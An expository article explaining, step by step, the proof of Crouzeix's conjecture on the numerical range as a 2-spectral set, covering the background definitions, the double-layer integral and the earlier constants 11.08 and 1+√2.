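# The proof of Crouzeix's conjecture by Shanmu Jin and GPT-5.6 Sol, step by step

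## The conjecture and the terms needed to read its proof

Crouzeix's conjecture, in matrix analysis, limits how large a function of a matrix can become. The French mathematician Michel Crouzeix formulated it in 2004. Shanmu Jin, a neurosurgery resident at Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing, proved it with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* (2026), the preprint containing the proof, was first posted by Jin on 27 July, and its current version dates from 7 August. Yicai Global (2026) reported on 14 August that Crouzeix had checked the proof and believed it correct.

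Every square matrix A has a numerical range, which is a certain region of the complex plane. Jin's theorem is that, for any polynomial p, the matrix p(A) stretches no vector by more than twice the largest value of |p| on that region. The factor 2 holds for matrices of every size and polynomials of every degree. Earlier proofs gave the factors 11.08 and then 1 + √2, about 2.414, as Lorist and Schwenninger recount in *A solution to Crouzeix's conjecture* (2026).

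A reader with a course in linear algebra and a little complex analysis can check the proof line by line. This section begins with the few notions in the proof that such courses often cover only briefly.

### Norm, adjoint, positive semidefinite

Vectors here are columns of n complex numbers with the usual Euclidean length. The norm of a matrix, ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector, and it equals the largest singular value of A. The diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 has norm 3. A less obvious case is the matrix that will matter most below, with a semicolon between its two rows:

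J = [0 1; 0 0].

The matrix J sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, 0). This never lengthens a vector and preserves the length of (0, 1), so ‖J‖ = 1.

The adjoint A∗ is the transpose of A with every entry replaced by its complex conjugate. For instance, J∗ = [0 0; 1 0], and the adjoint of [i 2; 0 1] is [−i 0; 2 1]. If x is a column, x∗ is a row, and x∗x is the squared length of x. A matrix is Hermitian if it equals its adjoint.

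A Hermitian matrix M is positive semidefinite when x∗Mx ≥ 0 for every vector x. For example, [2 1; 1 2] is positive semidefinite because x∗Mx = |x₁|² + |x₂|² + |x₁ + x₂|². The matrix [1 2; 2 1] is not, even though all its entries are positive, because x = (1, −1) gives x∗Mx = −2. For Hermitian X and Y, X ⪯ Y means that Y − X is positive semidefinite.

This ordering lets us express bounds on norms. The squared length of Ax is x∗A∗Ax, so ‖A‖ ≤ c is equivalent to A∗A ⪯ c²I, where I is the identity matrix. Proving T∗T ⪯ 4I therefore shows that a matrix T has norm at most 2, and Jin's main argument ends with an inequality of almost exactly this form.

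The real part of a matrix A is Re A = (A + A∗)/2. It is Hermitian even when A is not, and x∗(Re A)x is the real part of the complex number x∗Ax. For example, Re(I + J) = [1 ½; ½ 1] is positive semidefinite, but Re J = [0 ½; ½ 0] is not.

### Functions of a matrix, and why eigenvalues do not bound them

For a polynomial, f(A) means what one would guess: z² − 3z + 2 becomes A² − 3A + 2I. The definition extends to other functions most easily when A has an eigenbasis, that is, a basis of the whole space made up of eigenvectors of A. Every n × n matrix with n distinct eigenvalues has one. Put the eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix S and the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ into a diagonal matrix Λ. Then A = SΛS⁻¹, and

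f(A) = S · diag(f(λ₁), …, f(λₙ)) · S⁻¹.

So f(A) has the same eigenvectors as A, and f acts on the eigenvalues one at a time.

The matrix J has no eigenbasis, since all its eigenvectors are multiples of (1, 0). Because J² = 0, a power series in J stops after two terms, so f(J) = f(0)I + f′(0)J. This formula uses the derivative of f, which is why f has to be holomorphic (differentiable in the complex sense) near the eigenvalues, not just defined at them. Cauchy's integral formula, with the matrix in place of the point, gives a general definition that covers both cases: f(A) is 1/(2πi) times the integral of f(z)(zI − A)⁻¹ along a curve around the eigenvalues.

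When A is normal, meaning that AA∗ = A∗A, its eigenvalues determine the size of f(A). Normal matrices are exactly those with an orthonormal basis of eigenvectors. For these matrices S preserves lengths, so ‖f(A)‖ is the largest of the values |f(λᵢ)|.

Without normality this breaks down completely. The only eigenvalue of J is 0, and the polynomial p(z) = z vanishes there, yet p(J) = J has norm 1. No constant times 0 is at least 1. One might put this down to the missing eigenbasis, but distinct eigenvalues do not help. Take

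A = [0 t; 0 1]

for some large number t. The eigenvalues are 0 and 1, with eigenvectors (1, 0) and (t, 1), which are nearly parallel. The function f(z) = 2z − 1 has the values −1 and 1 at the eigenvalues, so its size there is 1. But f(A) = [−1 2t; 0 1], and a short calculation with singular values gives it the norm t + √(1 + t²). With t = 10 that is about 20.05. It is still true that ‖f(A)‖ is at most ‖S‖·‖S⁻¹‖ times the largest |f(λᵢ)|, only the factor in front has no ceiling: it grows without limit as the eigenvectors lean towards each other. A bound with a fixed constant has to measure f on some larger set, one that grows as A moves away from normality.

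### Numerical range and spectral set

The numerical range is such a set. It consists of all the complex numbers x∗Ax that arise from vectors x of length one:

W(A) = { x∗Ax : x∗x = 1 }.

The numerical range of A contains every eigenvalue of A, because Ax = λx gives x∗Ax = λ when x has length one. It is also convex, by the Toeplitz–Hausdorff theorem.

*Crouzeix's Conjecture*, a set of lecture slides by Overton (2022), gives three small examples. For the diagonal matrix with entries 5 + i and 5 − i, x∗Ax is a weighted average of the two entries, so the numerical range is the line segment between them. More generally, W(A) is the convex hull of the eigenvalues for any normal matrix A. The numerical range of [1 2; −3 4] is a filled ellipse. The third example is J, whose numerical range is a disk. Since x∗Jx = x̄₁x₂ can have any phase, and its modulus |x₁||x₂| takes every value from 0 to ½ when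 |x₁|² + |x₂|² = 1, W(J) is the closed disk of radius ½ around 0.

For the matrix [0 t; 0 1], the numerical range is a filled ellipse with foci at the two eigenvalues and a minor axis of length t. The maximum of |2z − 1| on this ellipse is √(1 + t²), about 10.05 when t = 10. Applying 2z − 1 to the matrix with t = 10 gives a matrix of norm about 20.05. For general t, the ratio of the norm to the maximum is 1 + t/√(1 + t²), which is always below 2 and approaches 2 as t grows.

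The proof starts by using the fact that the numerical range W(A) lies in the half-plane of numbers with nonnegative real part exactly when Re A is positive semidefinite. Shifting and rotating the matrix extends this to any half-plane, so W(A) lying on one side of a line is equivalent to a matrix inequality.

A last definition gives a name to the kind of bound at issue. A compact set K that contains the eigenvalues of A is a C-spectral set for A if

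‖f(A)‖ ≤ C · max |f(z)| over z in K

for every rational function f without poles on K. The choice of K and the size of C trade off against each other, and J shows how. The single point 0 is not a C-spectral set for J with any C, for the reason given above. The closed unit disk is a 1-spectral set for J, by a theorem of John von Neumann that covers every matrix of norm at most 1. The disk W(J) lies between the two, and the constant it needs is 2.

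### The statement

With these terms Jin's theorem takes one line. For every square complex matrix A and every polynomial p,

‖p(A)‖ ≤ 2 · max |p(z)| over z in W(A).

The same inequality holds with p replaced by any function f holomorphic on a neighbourhood of W(A). These functions include rational functions without poles on W(A), so W(A) is a 2-spectral set for A, which is the title of the preprint.

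The matrix J rules out any smaller constant. For p(z) = z, the left side is ‖J‖ = 1 and the largest |z| on W(J) is ½, so a constant C that works for all matrices must satisfy 1 ≤ C/2, or C ≥ 2. The difficulty lay in showing that no other matrix or function requires a constant larger than 2.

The inequality is far from tight for many pairs of matrix and function. Overton gives the characteristic polynomial of A as an example. Putting A into it gives the zero matrix, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, so the left side is zero, while the right side is positive unless A is a multiple of the identity. The theorem bounds the worst case over all functions. A stronger form, called the complete version, allows matrix-valued functions. It is a separate theorem, also with constant 2, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists it among the results that OpenAI released in October 2026.

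### What the bound is good for

Numerical analysts rarely compute f(A) directly when A is large. They replace f by a simpler function s, a polynomial or a rational function, and compute s(A). Applying the theorem to the difference f − s gives

‖f(A) − s(A)‖ ≤ 2 · max |f(z) − s(z)| over z in W(A).

The conjecture's bound reduces a question about matrices to one about approximating an ordinary function on a convex region of the plane, which has been studied extensively. Such estimates are used, for example, in rational Krylov methods, which approximate f(A)b for a given vector b by s(A)b, where s is a rational function.

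The theorem also applies to GMRES, a standard iterative method for solving a linear system Ax = b. After m steps, its residual (the vector b − Ax for the current guess x) has the smallest length that any p(A)r₀ can have, where r₀ is the starting residual and p is a polynomial of degree at most m with p(0) = 1. By the theorem, the residual's length is at most 2 · max |p| on W(A) times its starting length, for every such p. For example, if W(A) lies in the disk of radius 1 around 3, then p(z) = (1 − z/3)ᵐ bounds the ratio of the two lengths by 2 · 3⁻ᵐ, which is about 0.00003 after ten steps. The eigenvalues alone are not enough to give such a bound. Overton cites a 1996 theorem of Greenbaum, Pták and Strakoš that for any choice of eigenvalues and any nonincreasing sequence of residual lengths, some matrix with those eigenvalues produces that sequence.

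If 0 lies in W(A), the GMRES bound gives no useful information, because p(0) = 1 makes the maximum at least 1. Overton mentions using a root of A instead to get around this. Reducing the constant from 2.414 to 2 lowers these error bounds by about 17 percent but doesn't change how fast they fall with m, so the new constant is interesting mainly because it is the best possible.

### The proof in four steps

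In the main step, Jin works with a matrix B in place of A and a convex region in place of W(A). B is very close to A and has n distinct eigenvalues. The region is slightly larger than W(A), has a smooth boundary, and contains W(B). Dividing f by the maximum of |f| on this region lets us assume that |f| ≤ 1 there. The goal is then to prove that ‖T‖ ≤ 2, where T = f(B).

1. A positive integral. Integrate f along the boundary of the region, with a positive semidefinite matrix as the weight at each boundary point. The result is f(B) plus the adjoint of a second matrix, the companion term, which nobody asked for. The construction is classical. To confirm it, one checks that the weights really are positive semidefinite, which is where convexity and the half-plane property of W(B) come in, that they add up to 2I, and that the companion term is itself a function of B.

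2. One function that holds all powers. For each complex number w with |w| < 1, Jin puts (1 + wf)/(1 − wf) into the integral in place of f, and halves the result. This quotient has the expansion 1 + 2wf + 2w²f² + …, so the outcome, H(w), contains every power of T at once: it equals I + wT + w²T² + … plus a correction term that comes from the companions. The points to verify are that the series may pass through the integral, that H(0) = I, and that the real part of H(w) is positive semidefinite. One must also see that the correction term is a function of B∗. Because B has distinct eigenvalues, B∗ has an eigenbasis as well: if the columns of S are eigenvectors of B, those of (S⁻¹)∗ are eigenvectors of B∗. The correction term is diagonal in this second basis, which differs from the first unless B is normal. Its diagonal entries remain unknown.

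3. Sampling that cancels the unknown. A function such as H satisfies a whole family of inequalities. Choose finitely many points in the unit disk and a vector for each, combine the values of H at these points in a prescribed way (the Herglotz kernel), and the total is never negative. Jin takes the points to be half the complex conjugates of the eigenvalues of T, adds the origin, and picks the vector at the origin so that the correction term drops out. Jin credits ChatGPT with this idea, and the new content of the proof sits here. A checker has to confirm that the cancellation is exact, also when eigenvalues of T coincide, and then follow a page of algebra. What survives is an inequality between two sums, each built from the matrices (Tᵏ)∗(Tᵏ), one with the weights 1/2ᵏ and the other with 1/4ᵏ. It yields ‖T‖ ≤ 2.

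4. Limits. Matrices with distinct eigenvalues exist arbitrarily close to any A, and W(B) stays within distance ‖B − A‖ of W(A). Letting B tend to A, and then letting the region shrink onto W(A), carries the bound over to f(A). The thing to watch is whether anything in the bound for B deteriorates on the way. The factor ‖S‖·‖S⁻¹‖ would: it blows up when B approaches a matrix like J, which has no eigenbasis. In step 3 the eigenbasis serves to cancel the correction term, but no trace of S is left in the final inequality, so the constant is still 2 in the limit. The order of the limits matters as well, since W(B) has to lie inside the region each time one applies the main step.

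## The boundary integral that the proof inherits

Cauchy's formula writes f(B) as an integral over a curve around the eigenvalues of B, and this gives a direct bound on ‖f(B)‖. The norm of (zI − B)⁻¹ is at most 1 divided by the distance from z to W(B). If the curve has length L and stays at distance δ from W(B), then ‖f(B)‖ ≤ L/(2πδ) whenever |f| ≤ 1. This bound grows without limit as the curve approaches W(B), because taking norms inside the integral ignores any cancellation between its different parts.

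The double-layer integral avoids the problem by using positive semidefinite matrices as weights, so only their sum matters. That sum is 2I for every admissible curve. Jin took this integral from earlier work, and its full derivation is short.

### From Cauchy's formula to a density

Let Ω be a bounded, open, convex region that contains W(B) and has a smooth boundary. Let γ(t) trace the boundary once counterclockwise as t goes from 0 to 2π, with speed s(t) and outward normal ν(t), a complex number of modulus 1. Multiplying by i rotates ν 90° counterclockwise, into the direction of travel, so γ′ = iνs. The resolvent R(t) = (γ(t)I − B)⁻¹ exists because the eigenvalues of B lie in W(B), which is inside Ω, so none of them is on the boundary.

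Now put dγ = iνs dt into Cauchy's formula. The factor i cancels:

f(B) = 1/(2πi) ∫ f(γ) R dγ = ∫ f(γ) · (s/2π) νR dt.

This is a weighted sum of the boundary values of f, with the matrices (s/2π)νR as weights. These matrices are usually not Hermitian, so they cannot be positive semidefinite. Adding the adjoint makes them Hermitian:

D = (s/2π)(νR + ν̄R∗).

D is the double-layer density, a name from potential theory. We call the term with R the Cauchy layer and the term with R∗ the adjoint layer.

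In the 1 × 1 case, B is a single number z inside the curve, and D = (s/π) Re(ν/(γ − z)), which is 1/π times the rate at which the direction from z to γ(t) turns. Because the curve is convex, γ(t) always moves counterclockwise as seen from z, so D is positive. Over one circuit the direction turns through 2π, so D integrates to 2.

Malman, Mashreghi and colleagues (2024), in *Double-layer potentials, configuration constants and applications to numerical ranges*, describe the same density geometrically. If ρ is the radius of the circle that is tangent to the curve at γ and passes through z, the density per unit of arclength is 1/(2πρ). They state this for z on the curve, but the same calculation works for z inside it. For the centre of the unit circle, ρ is ½ at every boundary point, so the density is 1/π and its integral over the circumference 2π is again 2.

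### Why the density is positive semidefinite

Write Z = γI − B for the inverse of R. Since RZ = I and Z∗R∗ = I,

νR + ν̄R∗ = R (νZ∗ + ν̄Z) R∗.

To check this, multiply out the right side: RνZ∗R∗ is νR, and Rν̄ZR∗ is ν̄R∗. The matrix in the middle is 2 Re(ν̄Z), and unlike D it contains no inverse. Its quadratic form is easy to compute. For a vector x of length one,

x∗ Re(ν̄Z) x = Re(ν̄(γ − x∗Bx)).

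The right side is the component of γ − x∗Bx along the outward normal, which is the signed distance from the point x∗Bx to the tangent line at γ, positive on the inner side of the line.

This step uses both assumptions about the curve. W(B) lies inside the curve, so x∗Bx is a point of Ω. Since Ω is convex, all of it lies on the inner side of each of its tangent lines. The distance is therefore positive for every x, so Re(ν̄Z) is positive semidefinite.

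The remaining step is the congruence, which takes a matrix M to RMR∗. It preserves positive semidefiniteness because x∗RMR∗x is the quadratic form of M at the vector R∗x. Multiplying by the nonnegative number s/2π also preserves it, so D ⪰ 0 at every boundary point.

Without convexity, the argument fails even for 1 × 1 matrices. If the curve has a dent, the tangent line at some point of the dent cuts through the region, and D is negative at that point for any z beyond the line.

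The matrix J = [0 1; 0 0] shows what happens when the curve is convex but W(B) is not inside it. Take the circle of radius r around 0. The series for the resolvent stops after two terms, R = γ⁻¹I + γ⁻²J, and since sν = γ,

D = (1/2π) [2 1/γ; 1/γ̄ 2].

The eigenvalues of D are (2 + 1/r)/2π and (2 − 1/r)/2π. Both are nonnegative exactly when r ≥ ½, the radius of W(J). On the circle of radius 0.4, the smaller eigenvalue is −0.5/2π. That circle still surrounds the only eigenvalue of J, so Cauchy's formula holds, but positivity fails.

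Badea, Crouzeix and Delyon (2006) proved in *Convex domains and K-spectral sets* that, for a convex region containing the eigenvalues of B, the density is positive definite at every boundary point if and only if W(B) lies in the region. Schwenninger and de Vries (2024) showed in *The double-layer potential for spectral constants revisited* that the integral operators built from the density can also be used to characterise convexity.

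### Total mass and the map Φ

Put the constant function 1 into Cauchy's formula. The result is 1(B) = I, so the Cauchy layer integrates to I. Taking adjoints on both sides shows that the adjoint layer integrates to I as well. Hence

∫ D dt = 2I.

This step uses only that the curve goes once around the eigenvalues. It does not depend on convexity or the position of W(B). For J on the circle of radius r, the off-diagonal entries of D integrate to zero and the diagonal entries integrate to 2, whether or not r is large enough for positivity.

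Halving the integral gives a map from continuous functions φ on the curve to matrices:

Φ(φ) = ½ ∫ φ(γ(t)) D(t) dt.

Φ is linear and unital, meaning that Φ(1) = I. It is also positive. If φ ≥ 0 everywhere on the curve, then Φ(φ) is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices with nonnegative coefficients, so Φ(φ) ⪰ 0.

The proof needs a version of positivity for complex-valued functions. Because each D(t) is Hermitian, Φ maps the conjugate of φ to the adjoint of Φ(φ), so Re Φ(φ) = Φ(Re φ). Therefore, if φ has nonnegative real part on the curve, Φ(φ) has positive semidefinite real part.

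Positivity also controls the norm. If |φ| ≤ 1 on the curve, then ‖Φ(φ)‖ ≤ 1. The proof by Badea and colleagues takes two vectors u and v of length one and uses the inequality

|u∗Dv| ≤ ½ u∗Du + ½ v∗Dv,

which holds for any positive semidefinite D. Integrating the right side gives ½ · 2 + ½ · 2 = 2, and the ½ in the definition of Φ reduces this to 1. There is no δ in the estimate and no length of the curve, so it does not deteriorate as the curve approaches W(B).

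The map f ↦ f(B) sends f² to f(B)², but Φ(f²) and Φ(f)² are in general different.

### The companion term

For a function f holomorphic on a neighbourhood of the closed region, split D into its two layers:

2Φ(f) = ∫ f(γ) (s/2π) νR dt + ∫ f(γ) (s/2π) ν̄R∗ dt.

The first integral is f(B). The second is the adjoint of

∫ f̄(γ) (s/2π) νR dt,

where f̄ is the complex conjugate of f. This is Cauchy's integral again, with f̄ in place of f. Since f̄ is not holomorphic unless f is constant, the integral does not return f̄(B), which would have no meaning anyway. It returns the value at B of another function, the Cauchy transform of f̄:

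g(z) = 1/(2πi) ∫ f̄(γ)/(γ − z) dγ.

The function g is holomorphic inside the curve for any continuous boundary data, because z occurs only in the denominator. If B has distinct eigenvalues β₁, …, βₙ and eigenvectors in the columns of S, then R = S · diag(1/(γ − βᵢ)) · S⁻¹. Integrating entry by entry gives S · diag(g(βᵢ)) · S⁻¹, which is g(B). The result is the identity from which the rest of the proof starts:

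2Φ(f) = f(B) + g(B)∗.

The companion term is g(B)∗. It is a function of B∗, and Jin's later cancellation depends on that.

### The unit disk, and an ellipse

On the unit circle one can compute g by hand. Write f(z) = a₀ + a₁z + a₂z² + …. On the circle the conjugate of γ is 1/γ, so f̄(γ) = ā₀ + ā₁/γ + ā₂/γ² + …. For |z| < 1 the other factor in the integral is

1/(γ − z) = 1/γ + z/γ² + z²/γ³ + ….

Only the term 1/γ in the product contributes to the integral, and its coefficient is ā₀. So g is the constant ā₀, the conjugate of f(0), and the identity becomes

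2Φ(f) = f(B) + f(0)I.

For f = 1 it becomes 2I = I + I, and for f(z) = z it gives Φ(z) = B/2. The density for J with r = 1 confirms the second result for B = J. Multiplying D by γ and integrating leaves only the upper right entry, which is 1, so 2Φ(z) = J. The disk also shows that Φ is not multiplicative, since Φ(z²) = B²/2 while Φ(z)² = B²/4.

If f(0) = 0, the companion vanishes and ‖f(B)‖ = ‖2Φ(f)‖ ≤ 2 when |f| ≤ 1. Crouzeix and Palencia note in *The numerical range as a spectral set* (2017) that this is a theorem of Berger and Stampfli. If f(0) is not zero, the triangle inequality gives only the bound 2 + |f(0)|, which can be close to 3. Okubo and Ando proved in 1975, by a different method, that the bound 2 still holds. So even for the disk, where the companion is a multiple of I, the norm of Φ alone does not give the constant 2.

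On other regions the companion is usually not constant. Take the ellipse traced by γ = e^{it} + δe^{−it}, with 0 < δ < 1, and f(z) = z. The conjugate of γ equals δγ + (1 − δ²)e^{−it}. The part with e^{−it} extends to a holomorphic function outside the ellipse that tends to 0 at infinity, so its Cauchy transform vanishes inside. What is left is g(z) = δz, and hence

2Φ(z) = B + δB∗.

The largest |z| on the ellipse is 1 + δ, so ‖B + δB∗‖ ≤ 2(1 + δ). By the triangle inequality, ‖B‖ − δ‖B‖ ≤ 2(1 + δ), and hence ‖B‖ ≤ 2(1 + δ)/(1 − δ). For f(z) = z, this gives the constant 2/(1 − δ), which is 20 when δ = 0.9. A direct estimate gives a much smaller constant. Since W(B) lies in the ellipse, Re B has norm at most 1 + δ and B − Re B has norm at most 1 − δ. Therefore ‖B‖ ≤ 2, and the constant is at most 2/(1 + δ), or about 1.05 when δ = 0.9.

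The identity lets positivity bound the sum f(B) + g(B)∗, but the conjecture concerns f(B) alone. A bound on the sum doesn't by itself bound f(B), because two large matrices can have a small sum. Bounding g(B) separately doesn't obviously help, because g(B) is a function of the same matrix and poses the same kind of problem. Any proof along these lines needs some further relation between f(B) and g(B).

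### Who supplied what

The integral with positive weights goes back to Bernard and François Delyon's 1999 paper, *Generalization of von Neumann's spectral sets and integral representation of operators*. They used it to show that every bounded convex region has a finite constant that holds for all matrices whose numerical range lies inside it. Until then, it was not known whether any such constant existed. They also used the result to prove a conjecture of Burkholder in probability theory.

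Their constant depends on the shape of the region. Badea and Beckermann (2013), in *Spectral Sets*, give it as

3 + (2π · diameter² / area)³.

This is 515 for a disk, where the best constant is 2, and 512,003 for an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide. The formula gives no universal bound because the area of a thin region can be arbitrarily small compared with its diameter.

Badea and colleagues gave the equivalence between positivity and the position of W(B), and the short proof that the integral has norm at most 2. To handle the adjoint layer, they rewrote it as an integral of functions of B∗, one for each boundary point, and bounded each function using von Neumann's inequality for the half-plane on the inner side of the tangent at that point. The resulting constant still depends on the shape, but for ellipses it grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the axes.

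*Numerical range and functional calculus in Hilbert space* (Crouzeix, 2007) removed the dependence on shape, giving the first constant valid for all matrices. Crouzeix used the same positive density of mass 2I and treated very thin regions separately, with an integral based on a curve through the middle of the region instead of a single interior point.

According to Lorist and Schwenninger, Crouzeix's paper already contained every fact that their own proof of the conjecture uses, except an explicit statement that the difference 2Φ(f) − f(B) is the adjoint of a single function of B. Crouzeix and Palencia centred their argument on the Cauchy transform g and used it to obtain the constant 1 + √2.

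### What to check

The first case to rule out is a curve that touches W(B). Touching W(B) does not by itself break positivity. For J on the circle of radius ½, D has an eigenvalue 0 at every boundary point but is still positive semidefinite, and the proof never inverts D. *Degeneracy of the Operator-Valued Poisson Kernel Near the Numerical Range Boundary* (2026) describes how, in general, the smallest eigenvalue of the density tends to 0 as the curve approaches a boundary point of W(B) that is not an eigenvalue of B.

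Contact between W(B) and the boundary of Ω is worse at an eigenvalue, because the resolvent does not exist there. The total mass also changes. In the 1 × 1 case the density integrates to 1 instead of 2, because a smooth curve spans an angle of only π when viewed from a point on it. Jin's hypothesis that W(B) lies in the open region Ω rules out both problems, and a checker should confirm that it holds each time the identity appears.

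The boundary also has to be smooth enough, because at a corner the normal jumps and ν is no longer continuous. Malman and colleagues note that a convex curve has at most countably many corners, and they extend the scalar theory to such curves, with an extra point mass when z is at a corner. Jin avoids corners by using slightly larger curves. The boundary of W(A) itself does not work in general. For the diagonal matrix with entries 0, 1 and i, it is a triangle with an eigenvalue at each corner.

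Crouzeix's paper also requires strictly positive curvature, because it uses the direction of the tangent as a coordinate along the curve. Jin's derivation uses only a continuous normal and a continuous speed, so the boundary can have straight stretches.

The star on g(B)∗ is easy to forget, but the constant function f = i shows why it is needed. For this function, f(B) = iI and g = −i, so g(B)∗ = iI and f(B) + g(B)∗ = 2iI, as it should be. Without the star, the sum would be 0.

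Factors of 2 need the most care, because different papers normalise the density differently. Lorist and Schwenninger write it per unit of arclength as (1/π) Re(νR), which equals (1/2π)(νR + ν̄R∗) because the real part already contains a ½. The 2026 paper on degeneracy uses Re(νR) alone, which has mass 2πI. In *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* the density has mass 2I and Φ has the extra ½. Any slip can be caught by setting f = 1, since Φ(1) must be I and the two layers must contribute I each. A slip would also change the final bound, because Jin's central theorem takes the mass of the density as a parameter and bounds ‖f(B)‖ by that same number.

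## Earlier bounds and why they stopped at 1+√2

The general bounds before 2026 all start from the double-layer integral. For a function f with |f| ≤ 1, it gives

‖f(A) + g(A)∗‖ ≤ 2,

where g(A)∗ is the companion term. Ransford and Schwenninger (2017), in *Remarks on the Crouzeix–Palencia proof*, compare three ways of getting from this sum to f(A) alone. Delyon and Delyon inverted the map that takes f to the boundary values of f + ḡ. Crouzeix estimated g(A) directly and got 11.08. Crouzeix and Palencia multiplied by f(A) before taking norms and got 1 + √2.

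In this section A is any square matrix, possibly with repeated eigenvalues, and Ω is a smooth convex region that contains W(A).

### Two by two matrices

Crouzeix's 2004 paper contains both the conjecture and a proof for 2 × 2 matrices. That case comes down to a single number. Subtracting a multiple of I, rescaling and changing the orthonormal basis turns any non-normal 2 × 2 matrix with distinct eigenvalues into

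A = [1 2b; 0 −1], with b > 0.

The norm of A is a + b, where a = √(1 + b²), and W(A) is the filled ellipse with foci ±1 and semi-axes a and b.

Among all holomorphic f with |f| ≤ 1 on the region, at least one maximizes ‖f(A)‖, and it is called an extremal function. Crouzeix proved that such a function exists for n × n matrices in his 2004 paper, and Schwenninger and de Vries use this result in *On Abstract Spectral Constants* (2023). Crouzeix also found the function's form, as Bickel, Gorkin and colleagues recall in *Crouzeix's Conjecture and Related Problems* (2020). It is a conformal map of the region onto the unit disk, followed by a Blaschke product, which is a product of factors (z − α)/(1 − ᾱz) with |α| < 1, here at most n − 1 of them. Each factor has modulus 1 on the unit circle.

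For the 2 × 2 matrix above, the extremal function is an odd conformal map φ of the ellipse onto the disk. Therefore φ(−1) = −φ(1), so φ(A) = φ(1)A, and the theorem amounts to φ(1) ≤ 2/(a + b). The early proofs used an explicit formula for φ in terms of elliptic functions. *A Schwarz-Jack lemma, circularly symmetric domains and numerical ranges* (Mashreghi, Moucha and colleagues, 2025) instead uses monotonicity and convexity properties of φ.

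This approach doesn't extend easily to larger matrices. For n ≥ 3, W(A) need not be an ellipse, and there is no known formula for the zeros of the Blaschke product.

### From 11.08 to 1+√2

In 2007 Crouzeix proved that ‖g(A)‖ ≤ 9.08 for every f with |f| ≤ 1. Adding the 2 from the double-layer integral gives a bound of 11.08. Crouzeix thought the estimate very pessimistic, but wrote that to improve it drastically "we have to find a completely different method" (quoted in Greenbaum and Overton, *Numerical investigation of Crouzeix's conjecture*, 2018).

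Ten years later, Crouzeix and Palencia found a method that begins with the function g rather than the matrix g(A). They showed that if |f| ≤ 1 on Ω, then |g| ≤ 1 on Ω. Applied to a 1 × 1 matrix, that is, to a point z inside Ω, the integral identity gives f(z) + ḡ(z) as the integral of f over the boundary against a positive weight of total mass 2. As z moves to a boundary point ζ, half of the mass concentrates at ζ and contributes f(ζ), which cancels the f(ζ) on the other side. This leaves ḡ(ζ) equal to an average of the boundary values of f, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. So |g| ≤ 1 on the boundary, and by the maximum principle also inside.

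Let f be extremal, and write T = f(A), G = g(A) and κ = ‖T‖. Then ‖h(A)‖ ≤ κ for every holomorphic h with |h| ≤ 1 on Ω. In particular, ‖G‖ ≤ κ, so the triangle inequality alone gives κ ≤ 2 + κ, which is always true and therefore does not bound κ.

The bound on g is useful when G and T are adjacent in a product. Since GT = (gf)(A) and |gf| ≤ 1, we get ‖GT‖ ≤ κ, whereas multiplying the separate norms would give only κ².

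The short derivation due to Ransford and Schwenninger exploits this. Taking adjoints in 2Φ(f) = T + G∗ gives T∗ = 2Φ(f)∗ − G. Substitute this for the second T∗ in the product T∗TT∗T:

T∗TT∗T = 2T∗TΦ(f)∗T − T∗(TGT).

The left side is the square of the Hermitian matrix T∗T, so its norm is κ⁴. Since ‖Φ(f)‖ ≤ 1, the term with Φ(f)∗ has norm at most 2κ³. The matrix TGT is (fgf)(A), and |fgf| ≤ 1, so its norm is at most κ and the last term contributes at most κ². Hence

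κ⁴ ≤ 2κ³ + κ².

Dividing by κ² gives κ² ≤ 2κ + 1, or (κ − 1)² ≤ 2, so κ ≤ 1 + √2. Shrinking Ω onto W(A) then gives the same bound on the numerical range.

The argument uses the Crouzeix–Palencia bound on the companion function only to get |fgf| ≤ 1. The choice of four factors also matters. Starting from the two-factor product T∗T = 2Φ(f)∗T − GT gives κ² ≤ 3κ, and so only the constant 3. Replacing one T∗ in the middle of a longer product gives the four-factor inequality multiplied by a power of κ.

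The original proof by Crouzeix and Palencia is slightly longer and reaches the same quadratic inequality by inverting the matrix λ²I + (fg)(A), where λ is the norm of f(A). They also note that the argument works for matrix-valued f, so 1 + √2 was already a bound for the complete version.

### The lemma behind the proof is sharp

Very little about the numerical range appears in this derivation. Ransford and Schwenninger put what it needs into a lemma. Suppose that Ω is a bounded open set containing the eigenvalues of A, and that every f has some partner g with

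max |g| ≤ max |f| and ‖f(A) + g(A)∗‖ ≤ 2 max |f|.

Then ‖f(A)‖ ≤ (1 + √2) max |f|. The lemma doesn't require Ω to be convex or to contain W(A), and g can be any function with these two properties.

They then gave an example in which equality holds. Take A = [1 1; 0 0], with eigenvalues 0 and 1, and let Ω consist of two separate disks of radius ¼ around the eigenvalues. For any f,

f(A) = [f(1) f(1)−f(0); 0 f(0)].

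Let the partner g of f be constant on each disk, equal to minus the conjugate of f(0) around 0 and minus the conjugate of f(1) around 1. The diagonal entries cancel in the sum, so f(A) + g(A)∗ is f(1) − f(0) times [0 1; −1 0]. Its norm is |f(1) − f(0)|, which is at most 2 max |f|, and both hypotheses hold. If f is −1 on the disk around 0 and 1 on the other disk, then f(A) = [1 2; 0 −1], which has norm 1 + √2.

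The example shows that regrouping the terms can't by itself lower the bound to 2, so a proof has to use some property of the Cauchy transform that the partner in the example lacks. The example doesn't contradict Crouzeix's conjecture, because W(A) is convex and contains both eigenvalues, so it can't lie in the union of two separate disks.

Ransford and Schwenninger suggested one such property, that the Cauchy transform takes the constant function 1 to 1. In the example, the partner of 1 is −1, so defining Φ by the same identity gives Φ(1) = ½(I − I) = 0 instead of I. They asked whether the constant would fall to 2 if the rule giving the conjugate of g had to be linear and take 1 to 1. Lorist and Schwenninger settled a variant of this question in 2026.

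### A sign condition that would give 2

One can locate the loss more precisely by following a single vector. Let x be a unit vector with ‖Tx‖ = κ, so that f and x form an extremal pair. Writing one of the two factors Tx in ‖Tx‖² as 2Φ(f)x − G∗x gives

κ² ≤ 2κ − m, where m = Re x∗(fg)(A)x,

and therefore κ ≤ 1 + √(1 − m). If m ≥ 0, this is at most 2.

Bickel and colleagues proved that, for an extremal pair, x∗h(A)x is an average of the boundary values of h, with the same nonnegative weights for every h. Since |fg| ≤ 1, it follows that m ≥ −1, and m = −1 gives the bound 1 + √2 again. In the two-disk example, fg equals −1 everywhere, so m = −1 does occur under the hypotheses of the lemma.

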